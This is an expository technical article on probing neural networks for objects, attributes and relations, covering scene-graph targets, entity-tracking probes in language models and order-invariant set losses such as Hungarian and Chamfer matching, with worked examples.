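# Probing neural networks for objects, their attributes and their relations

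## What a probe is and why a scene does not fit in a flat vector

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a known fact about an input from the numbers that a larger neural network computes while processing it. For example, a probe might predict the colour of a cube in a picture from the numbers inside a network that classifies photographs. If it predicts well on pictures it was not trained on, those numbers contain the colour in a recoverable form. Most probes predict either a single label or a fixed list of numbers. A scene with several objects is harder to represent this way, because the number of objects varies, each has its own attributes, and the objects are related to one another.

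### Training and testing a probe

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on the results, which are called activations. Training sets the weights, whereas the activations change with every input. A transformer, the design behind most current language and vision models, keeps its activations as vectors called tokens, one for each piece of text or each square patch of an image. Before probing a network, the experimenter freezes its weights so that training the probe can't change them.

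The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which compares probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. The probe in that paper is a simple linear classifier. It takes the vector h of activations at some layer and computes softmax(Wh + b). W is a matrix with one row for each of the D possible labels, b is a vector of D numbers, and softmax turns the D scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only W and b, to raise the probability of the correct label.

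Alain and Bengio fitted such probes at successive depths of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error on held-out images fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The error falls because later layers arrange the information so that a linear map can extract it. They can't add information about the picture, since each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's output. A probe's score therefore depends partly on the probe itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes the score as a function of the probe, the data used to train and test it, the original network, and the data that trained the network.

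Randomly splitting video frames into training and test sets would put near-copies of the test frames into the training set, because neighbouring frames are almost identical, and a probe could score well by memorising them. The robot experiments in *Motion-guided Contrastive Regularization For Latent World Models* (2026) avoid this by assigning whole episodes to either training (9,000) or validation (1,000). *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter rule to images of coloured shapes, under which no test image has the same selection of colours and shapes as any training image.

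### Decodable and used

Success on held-out data shows that a fact is decodable, meaning that a probe of this kind can recover it from these activations. It does not show that the network uses the fact. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that activations can hold information left over from earlier processing that no later step uses.

The gap can be large. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) introduces BedBench, a benchmark in which models see two views of an object built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks and must count the blocks of each colour. Qwen3.5-27B, a model that takes images and text and answers in text, got every count right on 3.0% of the objects. A probe on the image vectors that enter the model's language part got every count right on 65.0%. Further training of the language part alone raised the model's score to 68.6%, so it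 is likely that the image vectors already contained the counts and the original model used them poorly.

To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers have to interfere with the network. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) gave diagrams of nodes and arrows to a smaller model of the same family. They located the image tokens from which a probe could decode a fact, overwrote them with an uninformative average, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from overwriting the same number of random tokens. For the shape of a node, overwriting at the input of the language part lowered accuracy by 52.0 percentage points more than the random control did. Near the end of the language part, the difference was zero, although probe accuracy on the image tokens had changed little from layer to layer. By then, the model had probably copied what it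 needed into the tokens of the question. A probe could still decode the shape from the image tokens, but the model's answer no longer depended on that information there.

Even a probe that is right where the network is wrong doesn't locate the fault. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives a counterexample. Let the correct answer Z be 0 or 1, let the network's last activation equal Z, and let its scores for answers 0 and 1 be 0 and Z − 2. The second score is always negative, so the network always answers "0", and a probe on the activation is right whenever the network is wrong. The second score is −2 when Z is 0 and −1 when Z is 1, so the scores still contain the correct answer, which is lost only when the network picks the higher score.

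A probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it may be spread over many tokens or have a form too complicated for the probe. A high score may also have nothing to do with what the network learned in training. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) recovered two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from a simulated network with random, untrained weights, once the network was about 100 units wide.

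### The scene graph

The world state of a scene at one moment consists of which objects exist, what attributes they have and how they are related. It can be written as a scene graph, which the survey *Visual Relationship Detection using Scene Graphs* (2020) defines as a pair G = (O, E). O contains the objects o₁ to oₙ, each with a class (such as "cube") and a set of attributes (such as "red"). E contains the edges, each a triplet of subject, relation and object.

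A small scene will serve as the running example:

| Object | Colour | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A | red | cube |
| B | blue | ball |
| C | green | cup |
| D | red | ball |

The graph's relations are left-of(A,B), left-of(A,C), in(B,C) and behind(D,A). The order of the objects matters, because in(B,C) means that the ball is in the cup and in(C,B) would mean the reverse. Four objects form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, and eight of them have no relation in this graph. *Neural Motifs* (2017) labels such pairs "background", so that every pair has a correct label to predict.

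The letters are for the reader's convenience. Nothing in the picture marks the cube as A, and if we swapped B and D throughout the graph, it would still describe the same scene.

### What goes wrong with a fixed list

One way to probe for a scene is to write it as one long vector (colour of object 1, class of object 1, colour of object 2, and so on) and train an ordinary probe to predict it. In some environments this works well. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) probed a network trained on Push-T, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block. Linear probes' predictions of the agent's location, the block's location and the block's angle correlated with the true values at 0.974, 0.986 and 0.902, respectively. Push-T always has one agent and one block, so each entry in the vector keeps the same meaning.

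The four objects in the running example have no fixed order, so all 4! = 24 ways of listing them are equally correct. Suppose the answer key lists A, B, C, D and the probe outputs a blue ball, a red cube, a green cup and a red ball, which are the same four objects with two of them swapped. The description is correct, but a place-by-place comparison marks half of the objects wrong.

The arbitrary order of the objects harms training more than scoring. If the answer key lists them in random order, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is the average over all orders, which is the same for every place in the list. In that average, red has a probability of 1/2 and blue and green have 1/4 each, while ball has 1/2 and cube and cup have 1/4 each. Choosing the most likely color and shape for each place then gives four red balls.

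Sorting the objects by a rule, say from left to right, removes the randomness but creates another problem. D is behind A, and if it is almost directly behind, a slight sideways movement of the camera swaps their order, so two entries of the list exchange their contents although the picture has hardly changed. *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett, 2019) describes the general form of this, called the responsibility problem. Suppose a network has two outputs that report the colours of two objects. Given blue and red, output 1 reports blue and output 2 red. Given blue and green, output 1 again reports blue and output 2 green. Given red and green, output 2 can't report both, so one of them has to move to output 1. Somewhere between these scenes a colour must switch outputs abruptly, and neural networks are bad at fitting such jumps. A matching loss, which pairs predicted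 objects with true ones before measuring any error, makes the order of the true objects irrelevant. It doesn't remove the jump, which comes from having a fixed output 1 and output 2. Avoiding the jump requires outputs that are themselves interchangeable.

The length of the list is also a problem. Without D the scene has three objects and three relations, and a list built for four objects has no room for a fifth. The number of possible relations grows faster than the number of objects, since n objects form n(n − 1) ordered pairs, or 12 for four objects and 90 for ten. Zhang and colleagues handle the varying size by padding every set to a fixed maximum and adding to each entry a number that marks it as real or empty. The order is still arbitrary after padding, since four objects can be placed in six positions in 360 ways.

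Listing only which attributes occur, without the objects, avoids both difficulties but loses the binding, that is, which attributes belong to the same object. Huang and colleagues call such a list the feature code of a scene: one entry per attribute, 1 if it is present and 0 if not. Its length is fixed, and it does not depend on the order of the objects. In the example, the entries for red, blue, green, cube, ball and cup are all 1. With these three colours and three classes, and no two objects alike, 45 different four-object scenes have this same code. Adding counts (two red things, two balls, one of everything else) still leaves five. One of the five contains a red cup, a green cube, a blue ball and a red ball, which is the original scene with the classes of A and C exchanged. The binding of relations is lost too, since "one thing is in another" fits both a ball in a cup and a cube in a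 cup.

Huang and colleagues contrast this with an object code, which has one entry for every possible combination of attributes. It separates all 45 scenes and is still a flat vector of fixed length, but it can get large. Three colours and three classes require 9 entries, the 8 colours and 8 shapes of their own test images require 64, and every further kind of attribute multiplies the number again. Two identical red balls would share one entry unless position also counted as an attribute. The object code is a workable target for small artificial worlds, but it has no entries for relations.

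### Three kinds of activations

The network's side of the problem varies too, because networks store a scene in different ways.

Some networks compress a scene into one summary vector. Maes and colleagues trained a world model, a network that predicts the next state of an environment from the current state and an action. It represents each video frame as a vector of 192 numbers. A probe can use this vector directly as input, but all the objects share the 192 numbers, and no part of the vector is reserved for the cube or the cup.

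Others keep a grid of tokens. A vision transformer that cuts a 224-pixel square image into 14-pixel patches has 16 × 16 = 256 tokens. An object may cover several patches, and each token also holds information about other parts of the image, because every layer of a transformer mixes information between tokens. In the vision encoder that Yoshida and colleagues probed, the colour and shape of a node were decodable mainly from patches near that node, while the number of nodes was decodable almost everywhere, including from empty background. The probe therefore needs a readout, a step that turns many tokens into the input of the final predictor. The simplest readout averages the tokens, which turns the grid back into a summary vector. In *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?*, probes on averaged tokens recovered exact colour counts for at most 3.5% of objects, whichever vision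 encoder supplied the tokens. A readout that learned which patches to attend to reached 61.7% on the encoder of Qwen3.5-27B. The improvement can't be attributed to the readout alone, because the second probe also had 800 training objects, while the first had only the 100 benchmark objects.

A third group of networks divides the state into slots, interchangeable vectors that are each meant to hold one object. *Do-JEPA* (2026) describes one such world model, C-JEPA, whose training hides whole slots so that the network must infer the missing object from the others. If the division works, a probe receives the objects already separated, but it can't rely on their order, because the slot that holds the cup in one scene may hold the cube in the next.

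### The order of work

Building a probe for a scene like this one involves five decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier.

1. Choose the target. Someone has to decide, for example, whether left-of(A,C) is a fact to predict in its own right or something to calculate from predicted positions.
2. Choose the readout and the loss. The readout depends on which of the three kinds of activations the network offers, and the loss on whether the target has an order.
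3. Test binding and relations separately. A probe that finds red, green, cube and cup should also have to tell the red cube and green cup from a red cup and green cube.
4. Score the result. A probe may find three of the four objects and place the ball in the cup but miss that D is behind A, and the score has to give sensible partial credit.
5. Compare with baselines. If balls in the training scenes are usually in cups, a predictor that has only the words "ball" and "cup" will get in(B,C) right without any access to the picture.

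## Choosing what the probe must predict

There are at least five formats for describing the scene with the red cube, the blue ball, the green cup and the red ball. If a format has no place for a fact, that fact can't show up in the results, however clearly the network represents it. The table gives the size of each format for four and for ten objects, assuming three colours, three classes, three kinds of relation (left-of, in, behind) and three coordinates per position.

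| Format | The running example | Entries, 4 objects | Entries, 10 objects | No place for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | position of the red cube, position of the blue ball, and so on | 12 | 30 | objects outside the fixed cast |
| Yes/no code | 1 for red cube, blue ball, green cup and red ball, 0 for the other five combinations | 9 | 9 | duplicates, relations |
| Set of records | (red, cube, position), (blue, ball, position) and two more, in any order | 40 | 100 | relations that don't follow from the records |
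| Propositions | red(A), cube(A), in(B,C) and so on | 60 | 330 | objects without a name |
| Distance matrix | A is one step from B, C and D; B is one step from C; D is two steps from B and C | 6 | 45 | attributes, kind and direction of a relation |

The yes/no code is the object code from the previous section. Its size depends on the attributes, not on the number of objects, so a code with nine entries can't give each of ten objects its own entry. Huang and colleagues suggest counting location as an attribute for objects that look alike, but this makes the code much larger. A coarse grid of nine locations would raise the 64 entries for their 8 colours and 8 shapes to 576. Adding an entry for every statement of the form "a red cube is left of a blue ball" would take another 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries. Replacing yes and no with counts would record that there are two red balls, but not which of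 them is behind the cube.

A set of records grows only in proportion to the number of objects, and it can hold exact positions and duplicates. *Multiset-Equivariant Set Prediction with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses this format for CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with up to ten objects. Each record has 18 numbers for properties such as coordinates, size, colour and material, and a 19th marking the record as real or empty, so the largest scene takes 190 numbers.

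Propositions are the most expressive of the five. In the running example, 24 of them concern the colour or class of one object and 36 concern an ordered pair. The probe has to accept the 12 that are true and reject the other 48. It also needs some way to identify which object "B" is. A text usually names the object, but in an image the experimenter has to point to it in some way.

The distance matrix records the number of steps between each pair of objects in the scene graph, ignoring the direction of the edges. It is therefore the same whether the ball is in the cup or the cup is in the ball. It suits structural probes, which a later section covers.

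### When the cast never changes

A probe needs to predict only a fixed-length vector when the same few objects appear in every scene. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that had learned to simulate the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens, and its transformer predicts the tokens that follow. DIAMOND generates the next frame by removing noise from an image. For Breakout, the targets were the ball's horizontal and vertical position, the paddle's horizontal position and the score. For Pong, they were the ball's horizontal and vertical position and each paddle's vertical position. The true values came from the console's memory.

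Zhang trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each layer, on 10,000 frames per game. The measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average value, and negative for worse ones. These are the Breakout results at the best layer:

| Input to the probe | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
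| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the game score from the pixels, so near-perfect results for them reveal little about the networks. The ball is more informative because the networks make it easier to read than it is in the pixels. A small nonlinear probe raised the result for the ball's horizontal position to 0.91 in both models. In Pong, linear probes reached 0.97 for the ball with IRIS and 0.98 with DIAMOND.

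Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the direction that the ball probe found. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more (r = 0.97), which Zhang takes as evidence that the model uses that direction. The evidence is weak, because larger pushes in almost any direction would probably do the same, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions.

Even this target is incomplete, since its four variables cover Breakout's wall of bricks only through the score. Each brick stays in place until the ball breaks it, so the fixed vector could include a yes/no entry for each one without ambiguity about the order of the entries. The target also omits the ball's speed, and Zhang notes that probes on single frames may miss what the transformer encodes about change over time.

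### Propositions about text worlds

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) describes probes of two language models, BART and T5, after further training on text from two small worlds. In Alchemy, the text lists the contents of seven beakers and then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld is a text adventure with rooms, containers and things to pick up. The probe must predict the truth of propositions such as "the third beaker has 2 green" or "the key is in the chest".

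The probe runs the proposition, as an English sentence, through the same frozen network and averages the resulting token vectors. It then averages the vectors of the tokens where the original text mentions the object, or both objects for a relation. A trained linear map compares the two averages and labels the proposition true, false or (in TextWorld) unknown. In Alchemy only one description of a beaker can be true, so the probe labels the highest-scoring description true and the rest false. When the experimenters replaced the English sentence with a hand-coded list of features, the share of beakers the probe got right in BART fell from 75.0% to 45.7%.

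For T5, the probe got 75.5% of beakers right but only 14.3% of whole states, which require all seven beakers to be right. If errors on different beakers were independent, 0.755⁷, or 14.0%, of states would be fully correct, so the low whole-state accuracy follows from the per-beaker accuracy. A baseline that assumes nothing ever changes gets 62.7% of beakers right and no whole states. In TextWorld, the probe got every proposition right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, and for 53.8% of whole states. Always guessing the most frequent answer gives 81.8% and 1.8%.

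The many beakers that never change inflate the beaker score, because the text states their contents outright. With BART, the probe was wrong on 13.3% of the unchanged beakers and 44.6% of those that an instruction had changed. The proposition format makes it easy to break down errors this way. In TextWorld, the probe mislabelled 11.8% of the propositions about which room lies north, south, east or west of another, but 1.2% of those about what is in what.

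### The whole state or the part in question

Probes for the whole state can fail on a network that tracks part of it well. Tang, Zhao and colleagues showed this in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026), using a text about seven boxes. The text lists the contents of each box, then describes up to 12 operations that add, remove or move objects, and ends with "Box 1 contains the". All the probes are linear and read the activations at the final "the".

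The probes differ only in their targets. The 100 global probes, one for each possible object, predict which of the seven boxes holds the object or whether it is absent, so each has eight possible answers. The 100 local probes predict, yes or no, whether each object is in the box that the sentence is about. A third set of yes/no probes predicts only whether the text mentions the object. Since "absent" is nearly always correct, the researchers also computed accuracy over the mentioned objects alone. On CodeLlama-13B, the global probes stayed below 0.3 on this measure, with chance at about 0.12. The local probes came close to 0.9, with chance at about 0.5, and the mention probes also did well.

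The greater difficulty of an eight-way question over a yes/no question is unlikely to explain the gap. A correct global answer contains the local one, so a network that kept the whole state at this token should have done well on both. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't update a representation of all the boxes as it reads, but gathers information about one box when the sentence requires it. They also found no running record when they probed the text describing the operations.

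Interventions on other models support this. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, studied prompts in which two boxes swap contents. They copied activations between runs with different boxes and objects to see which positions determined the answer. The object's name came directly from its first mention, while information about the swap took effect mostly when the model processed the question. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) were enough for an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 1.00 for the full model and an average of 0.34 for random sets of 38 heads.

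A third possible target is the initial state, as the text first declares it. On a task with the same kind of boxes, Ravulapalli and Chadha decoded it with an accuracy of 0.54 to 0.87, but the current state with only 0.00 to 0.29. If the test scenes contain few changes, a probe could therefore score well on the current state by predicting the initial one.

Li, Cao and Cheung (2024), in *Do LLMs Build World Representations?*, argue that the choice of what to predict explains why earlier probing studies reached opposite conclusions. In their planning task, a language model has to move objects between containers until they match a goal. One probe target was the complete state: what each container holds, what the agent carries and where the agent is. The narrowest target included only what determines the best next action: which object to handle next and its direction. Models that could do the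 task preserved the facts needed for the goal better than the complete state.

Such a comparison works only if the two targets differ. In the board game Othello, the legal moves nearly determine the board, so recovering the board with a probe doesn't show whether the network models the game or only the next move. For the running example, one would train separate probes on the same activations to predict the whole graph and the answer to a single question, such as what is in the cup.

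### Identical and hidden objects

The eight-way target works in the boxes task only because no object ever appears twice. It cannot represent a pill that is in both Box 0 and Box 3. The lack of duplicates also hid a fault in the models. When Tang and colleagues wrote new texts in which two boxes each contained a pill and an operation removed one pill, CodeLlama-13B also dropped the other in 56% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 27%. A separate target for each combination of object and box can represent a pill in two boxes, though it cannot distinguish two pills in one box from a single pill. The same researchers used such targets elsewhere in the study, with 700 probes for 100 objects and 7 boxes, each predicting "does not exist", "exists" or "removed".

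A set of records can list two identical red balls, which strictly makes it a multiset, a collection that allows repeats. These repeats can be hard for a probe to predict. Many set predictors refine a list of vectors with operations that treat every vector alike, so two vectors that start equal stay equal. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested this by asking models to number the repeats in a list, turning a, a, b into a0, a1, b0. Models of this type got 0% of the lists right. Nearly equal vectors are also hard to separate, because a small difference in the input would have to produce a large one in the output.

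For hidden objects, "present" and "visible" have to be separate targets. If the green cup hides the blue ball completely, a target that lists only visible objects rewards a network that no longer represents the ball. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, studied V-JEPA 2, a video model whose encoder represents the regions it receives and whose predictor fills in the representation of regions hidden from the encoder. They rendered scenes in which a box closes over a ball and moves on. For 3.5 seconds afterwards, a linear probe on the encoder's tokens for the box detected whether the box held the ball with an accuracy of 0.91 to 1.00. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The predictor works within the same clip as the encoder, so it had access to the information. However, the encoder's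 score doesn't show that the encoder could carry this information from one clip to the next.

Such tests need scenes where the right answer is "absent". Xie and Alanwar tested Cosmos, a model that predicts video piece by piece, on a ball hidden inside a moving box. Cosmos appeared to retain information about the ball when they compared this scene with one where the box had never held a ball. The effect disappeared when they compared it with a scene where the ball left the picture just as the box closed. Cosmos predicted a ball somewhere in the scene, and a probe for presence alone would have counted that as success, so the target has to include the hidden object's location.

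Attributes are also harder to recover when objects are partly hidden. Huang and colleagues lowered the camera in CLEVR scenes so that objects overlapped more. The share of binding information their probes recovered, beyond what the features alone explain, fell from 58.7% to 45.0%.

### Continuous, implied and unknowable facts

Continuous attributes fit badly into a yes/no code, because an object near the border between two bins changes its label when it moves slightly. Angles cause trouble even as plain numbers, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction, but training on degrees treats predicting one for the other as a large error. The probes in *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) instead predict the cosine and sine of the angle, which change smoothly through the full circle. The paper reports errors in degrees and centimetres so that readers can judge whether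 they matter. If an object looks the same after a quarter turn, as a plain cube does, the target should be the cosine and sine of four times the angle, so that the four orientations that look identical share the same target.

Some relations follow from others. In the running example, the cube is left of the cup and the ball is in the cup, so the cube is left of the ball. Adding right-of(B,A) would repeat that last fact. If the target includes all of these relations, the probe is scored several times for the same information. A simple solution is to predict positions and calculate left-of and behind from them, with separate targets for relations such as "in", which also depend on shape. Testing whether the network itself draws the inference requires keeping the implied relation in the target, and the test scenes should include cases where the stated relations don't determine the answer.

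Finally, a simulator's state includes facts that the network had no chance to learn. A TextWorld player who has not left the bedroom can't know what is in the kitchen, so the network should not be marked wrong for missing it. But labelling every unseen fact unknown would be too strict, because the generated worlds resemble one another and a model trained on many games can guess some of these facts. Li and colleagues therefore trained a second BART to predict the true and false facts from the text alone, and labelled a proposition unknown when that model was not confident. A label of "true" can then mean "usually true in games like this one", so a probe may predict it correctly even if the network has tracked nothing in the current game.

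## Training a probe that outputs a set of objects

A set-valued probe outputs an unordered collection of records, one per object, so its training loss must be the same for every ordering of the objects.

### Losses that ignore order

A function is permutation-invariant if reordering its inputs leaves its value unchanged, as with the sum of a list of numbers. If the rows of X are the objects, then f(PX) = f(X) for every permutation matrix P. A function is permutation-equivariant if reordering its inputs reorders its outputs in the same way, so g(PX) = P g(X), as with doubling every number in a list. A loss that compares a predicted set with a true one has to be invariant to the order of both.

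A matching loss achieves this by pairing predictions with true objects first. Let C(i, j) be the cost of pairing prediction i with true object j, for instance the squared distance between their records. The Hungarian loss uses the cheapest one-to-one pairing π:

Hungarian loss = min over π of Σᵢ C(i, π(i))

Suppose the scene contains only the red cube A, the blue ball B and the green cup C, and the probe's three predictions have these costs:

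| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction 1 | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Prediction 2 | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| Prediction 3 | 8 | 8 | 1 |

A greedy method takes the lowest-cost pairs first. It pairs prediction 1 with A and prediction 3 with C, at a cost of 1 each, which leaves prediction 2 with B at a cost of 7, for a total of 9. The best assignment pairs 1 with B, 2 with A and 3 with C, for a total of 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The other four assignments have totals between 17 and 23.

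Checking every pairing is easy for three objects, but ten objects have 3,628,800 pairings. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing of n objects in on the order of n³ steps. It subtracts the smallest entry of each row from that row (here 1, 2 and 1), then does the same for each column (0, 1 and 0). Every complete pairing uses one entry from each row and column, so the subtractions lower every pairing's total by 5. The remaining rows are (0, 0, 7), (0, 4, 6) and (7, 6, 0). The zeros contain a complete pairing, 1–B, 2–A, 3–C, and no pairing can have a lower total because no entry is negative. When the zeros don't contain a complete pairing, the algorithm makes further adjustments until they do.

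The pairing then stays fixed while the training step adjusts the probe's weights. In *ASPIRE* (2026), which predicts sets of physical configurations, gradients flow only through the selected pairs, not through the cost table used to select them.

### Nearest neighbours and duplicates

The Chamfer loss drops the one-to-one rule. It pairs each prediction with the nearest true object and each true object with the nearest prediction, then adds the costs in both directions:

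Chamfer loss = Σᵢ minⱼ C(i, j) + Σⱼ minᵢ C(i, j)

In the table above, the row minima and the column minima are both 1, 2 and 1, so the loss is 8. A is the nearest object to predictions 1 and 2, and prediction 1 is the nearest prediction to A and B. Training therefore pulls prediction 1 towards both A and B but prediction 2 only towards A, so nothing makes prediction 2 move to a different object.

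The Chamfer loss also fails on repeated objects. *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (Zhang and colleagues) points out that the loss between [a, a, b] and [a, b, b] is zero. If a scene contains two identical red balls and a cup, a probe that outputs one red ball and two cups therefore gets a loss of zero. The probe can even output the wrong number of objects, since the loss between [1, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 2, 2] is also zero (Zhang, 2019, *Learning to Represent and Predict Sets with Deep Neural Networks*). When all the true objects differ and the probe has exactly one output for each, only the correct set gives a loss of zero. But a probe for scenes of varying size has spare outputs, which can duplicate an object without increasing the loss.

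The Chamfer loss takes fewer steps, on the order of n². For ten objects, this is about 100 steps, compared with 1,000 for the Hungarian algorithm. The difference hardly matters when training a probe, but Zhang and colleagues found the Hungarian algorithm too slow for turning images of handwritten digits into sets of up to 342 points, so they used the Chamfer loss.

*Set Prediction without Imposing Structure as Conditional Density Estimation* (Zhang, Burghouts and Snoek, 2020) compared the two losses on those digit sets with the same model. In units of 10⁻⁴, training with the Chamfer loss gave a Chamfer error of 0.9 and a Hungarian error of 1,600.2, while training with the Hungarian loss gave errors of 2.8 and 3.2. The model trained with the Chamfer loss drew the outlines better but put the wrong number of points in each part, which the Chamfer loss does not penalize. The Hungarian loss, which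 matches points one to one, is therefore the better choice for a probe that should report how many objects there are.

### The cost of one pair

The cost of a pair is usually a sum of terms, one for each attribute. *ROAD* (2026) uses a weighted sum of a classification term and a regression term. For a category such as colour, the term is usually the cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the probe gives to the true colour. For a position, it is usually the squared error or the Huber error. The Huber error is squared for small differences but grows linearly for large ones, so a few bad predictions don't dominate training. Zhang and colleagues found that it made training less sensitive to its settings.

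The weights can change which prediction is paired with which object. Suppose the blue ball is at position 1 on a line and the red ball is at position 3. Prediction 1 is at 1.2 and gives red a probability of 0.9 and blue 0.1. Prediction 2 is at 2.8 and gives red a probability of 0.1 and blue 0.9. Each prediction is close to a ball of the wrong colour.

| Weight on squared position error | Cost of pairing by position | Cost of pairing by colour |
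|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.69 | 6.69 |
| 0.5 | 4.65 | 3.45 |

With a weight of 1, the algorithm pairs each prediction with the nearby ball, and training treats the colours as wrong. With a weight of 0.5, it pairs by colour and treats the positions as wrong. The predictions are the same, but an experimenter who reports errors per attribute would draw opposite conclusions about what the network represents. Switching from metres to centimetres also changes the relative weight, because it multiplies squared position errors by 10,000.

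The pairing and the training loss can use different weights. *From Clips to Streams* (2026), which finds sentences in sign-language video, keeps two sets of weights but gives their shared terms the same values (apart from one switched-off term), so that the candidate the algorithm selects is also the one with the lowest loss. In a probe for binding, there is a reason to use different values. If position alone determines the pairs, a colour error means that the probe found the wrong colour at that place. This works only if the probe locates objects well enough to identify them. The experimenter should report the weights used.

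Matching also gives partial credit for near misses. *Don't double it* (2026) describes a model that predicts hidden cars on a grid. Without matching, a prediction slightly to one side of a car counts as two errors, a missed car and a false alarm, whereas matching treats it as only a small position error.

### Scenes of varying size

The one-to-one loss requires two collections of equal size. The standard way to achieve this comes from DETR, an object detector that Carion, Massa and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers*, designed to draw a box around each object in a photograph and name its class. DETR has a fixed number of outputs, N = 100, while the photographs contain seven objects on average and at most 63. A later section describes its decoder. Its loss works as follows:

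1. Pad the list of true objects to length N with entries of the class "no object".
2. For each real object and each prediction, compute a cost: the box error minus the probability of the correct class. Pairing any prediction with a padding entry costs zero.
3. Find the cheapest pairing with the Hungarian algorithm.
4. For every pair, add −log p of the correct class, which may be "no object". For real objects, also add the box error.

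The pairing uses p itself, while the training loss uses −log p. Carion and colleagues used p for the pairing because it stays between 0 and 1, and so has a similar scale to the box error, and because it worked better. Each padding entry adds the same constant to the total that the algorithm minimizes, whichever prediction it is paired with, so padding doesn't influence which predictions are paired with real objects.

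A model could do well on this loss by always outputting "no object", since 93 of the 100 entries are padding in an average photograph. Carion and colleagues therefore divided the classification loss for padding entries by 10, so the 93 entries count as 9.3, close to the seven real objects. A probe with ten outputs for the four objects of the running example has only six padding entries, which would count as 0.6 after dividing by 10. The loss would then barely penalize the probe for predicting objects in its spare outputs, so a much smaller correction would suit it.

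DETR's box error combines the difference in coordinates with a measure of overlap, because the same relative mistake produces a larger coordinate difference for a large box than for a small one. Average precision, a score that rises when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms, was 40.6 with both terms, 39.9 with overlap alone and 35.8 with coordinates alone. *An End-to-End Transformer Model for 3D Object Detection* (2021) adapts the method to three dimensions, with a geometric and a semantic term in the pairing cost. Like DETR, it trains unmatched predictions only to output the background class.

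*SDR* (2026), which compares sets of statements in radiology reports, handles sets of different sizes without padding. It pairs every member of the smaller set with a member of the larger one, then adds a penalty for those left over. This penalty is either a fixed amount or the distance to the nearest neighbour. With the nearest-neighbour rule, an extra prediction that copies a real object adds no penalty, as with the Chamfer loss, so the fixed penalty is safer for a probe that must output the right number of objects.

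### Sorting, soft pairing and Set Cross Entropy

Sorting both lists by one attribute, such as horizontal position, removes the need for an assignment algorithm. Abrupt changes still occur when two objects swap places, as the review *Set-to-Sequence Methods in Machine Learning* (2021) also notes. Also, if a probe misses the leftmost of four objects but describes the other three correctly, each of them is one place too early, and a place-by-place comparison counts all three as wrong. Sorting suits objects with a stable order, such as the numbered beakers in the Alchemy texts.

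Soft assignment can divide each prediction's weight among several true objects. It replaces the pairing with a table of non-negative weights P(i, j) whose rows and columns all have the same sum, and minimises Σ P(i, j) C(i, j) + ε Σ P(i, j) log P(i, j). The second term spreads the weights out, more strongly for larger ε. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the table by rescaling the rows and columns of exp(−C/ε) in turn until they all have the required sum. For the three-object table with ε = 1, about 88% of prediction 1's weight goes to B and most of the rest to A. As ε approaches zero, the result approaches the Hungarian pairing.

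DETR trains end to end with Hungarian matching by passing gradients through the chosen pairs. The pairing changes only at ties, and everywhere else the loss has an ordinary gradient. *Optimal transport unlocks end-to-end learning for single-molecule localization* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues for the soft version because the Hungarian step is not differentiable and so prevents end-to-end learning. The practical difference between the two seems modest. *GEKey* (2026), which locates key points on 3D shapes, found that Sinkhorn made optimisation more stable, but accuracy rose faster in the early epochs (passes through the training data) with Hungarian matching, which became the paper's main method. A soft pairing also trains each prediction partly towards the wrong object, so ε should be small by the end of training.

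Asai (2018), in *Set Cross Entropy*, proposed a loss that needs no pairing. Let pᵢ(j) be the probability that prediction i gives to exactly the attributes of true object j. Then:

Set Cross Entropy = −Σⱼ log Σᵢ pᵢ(j)

The loss is low when the predictions together give each true object enough probability. For example, suppose two objects have the yes/no attributes (0, 1) and (0, 0), and two predictions both give the attributes probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5. Each prediction gives each object a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so each object's total is 0.9 and the loss is −2 log 0.9 = 0.21. If the second prediction changes to 0.9 and 0.5, which is worse because both objects have 0 for the first attribute, the loss rises to 1.39. Matching each true object to its nearest prediction, which is one half of the Chamfer loss, gives 1.60 in both cases because it ignores the second prediction.

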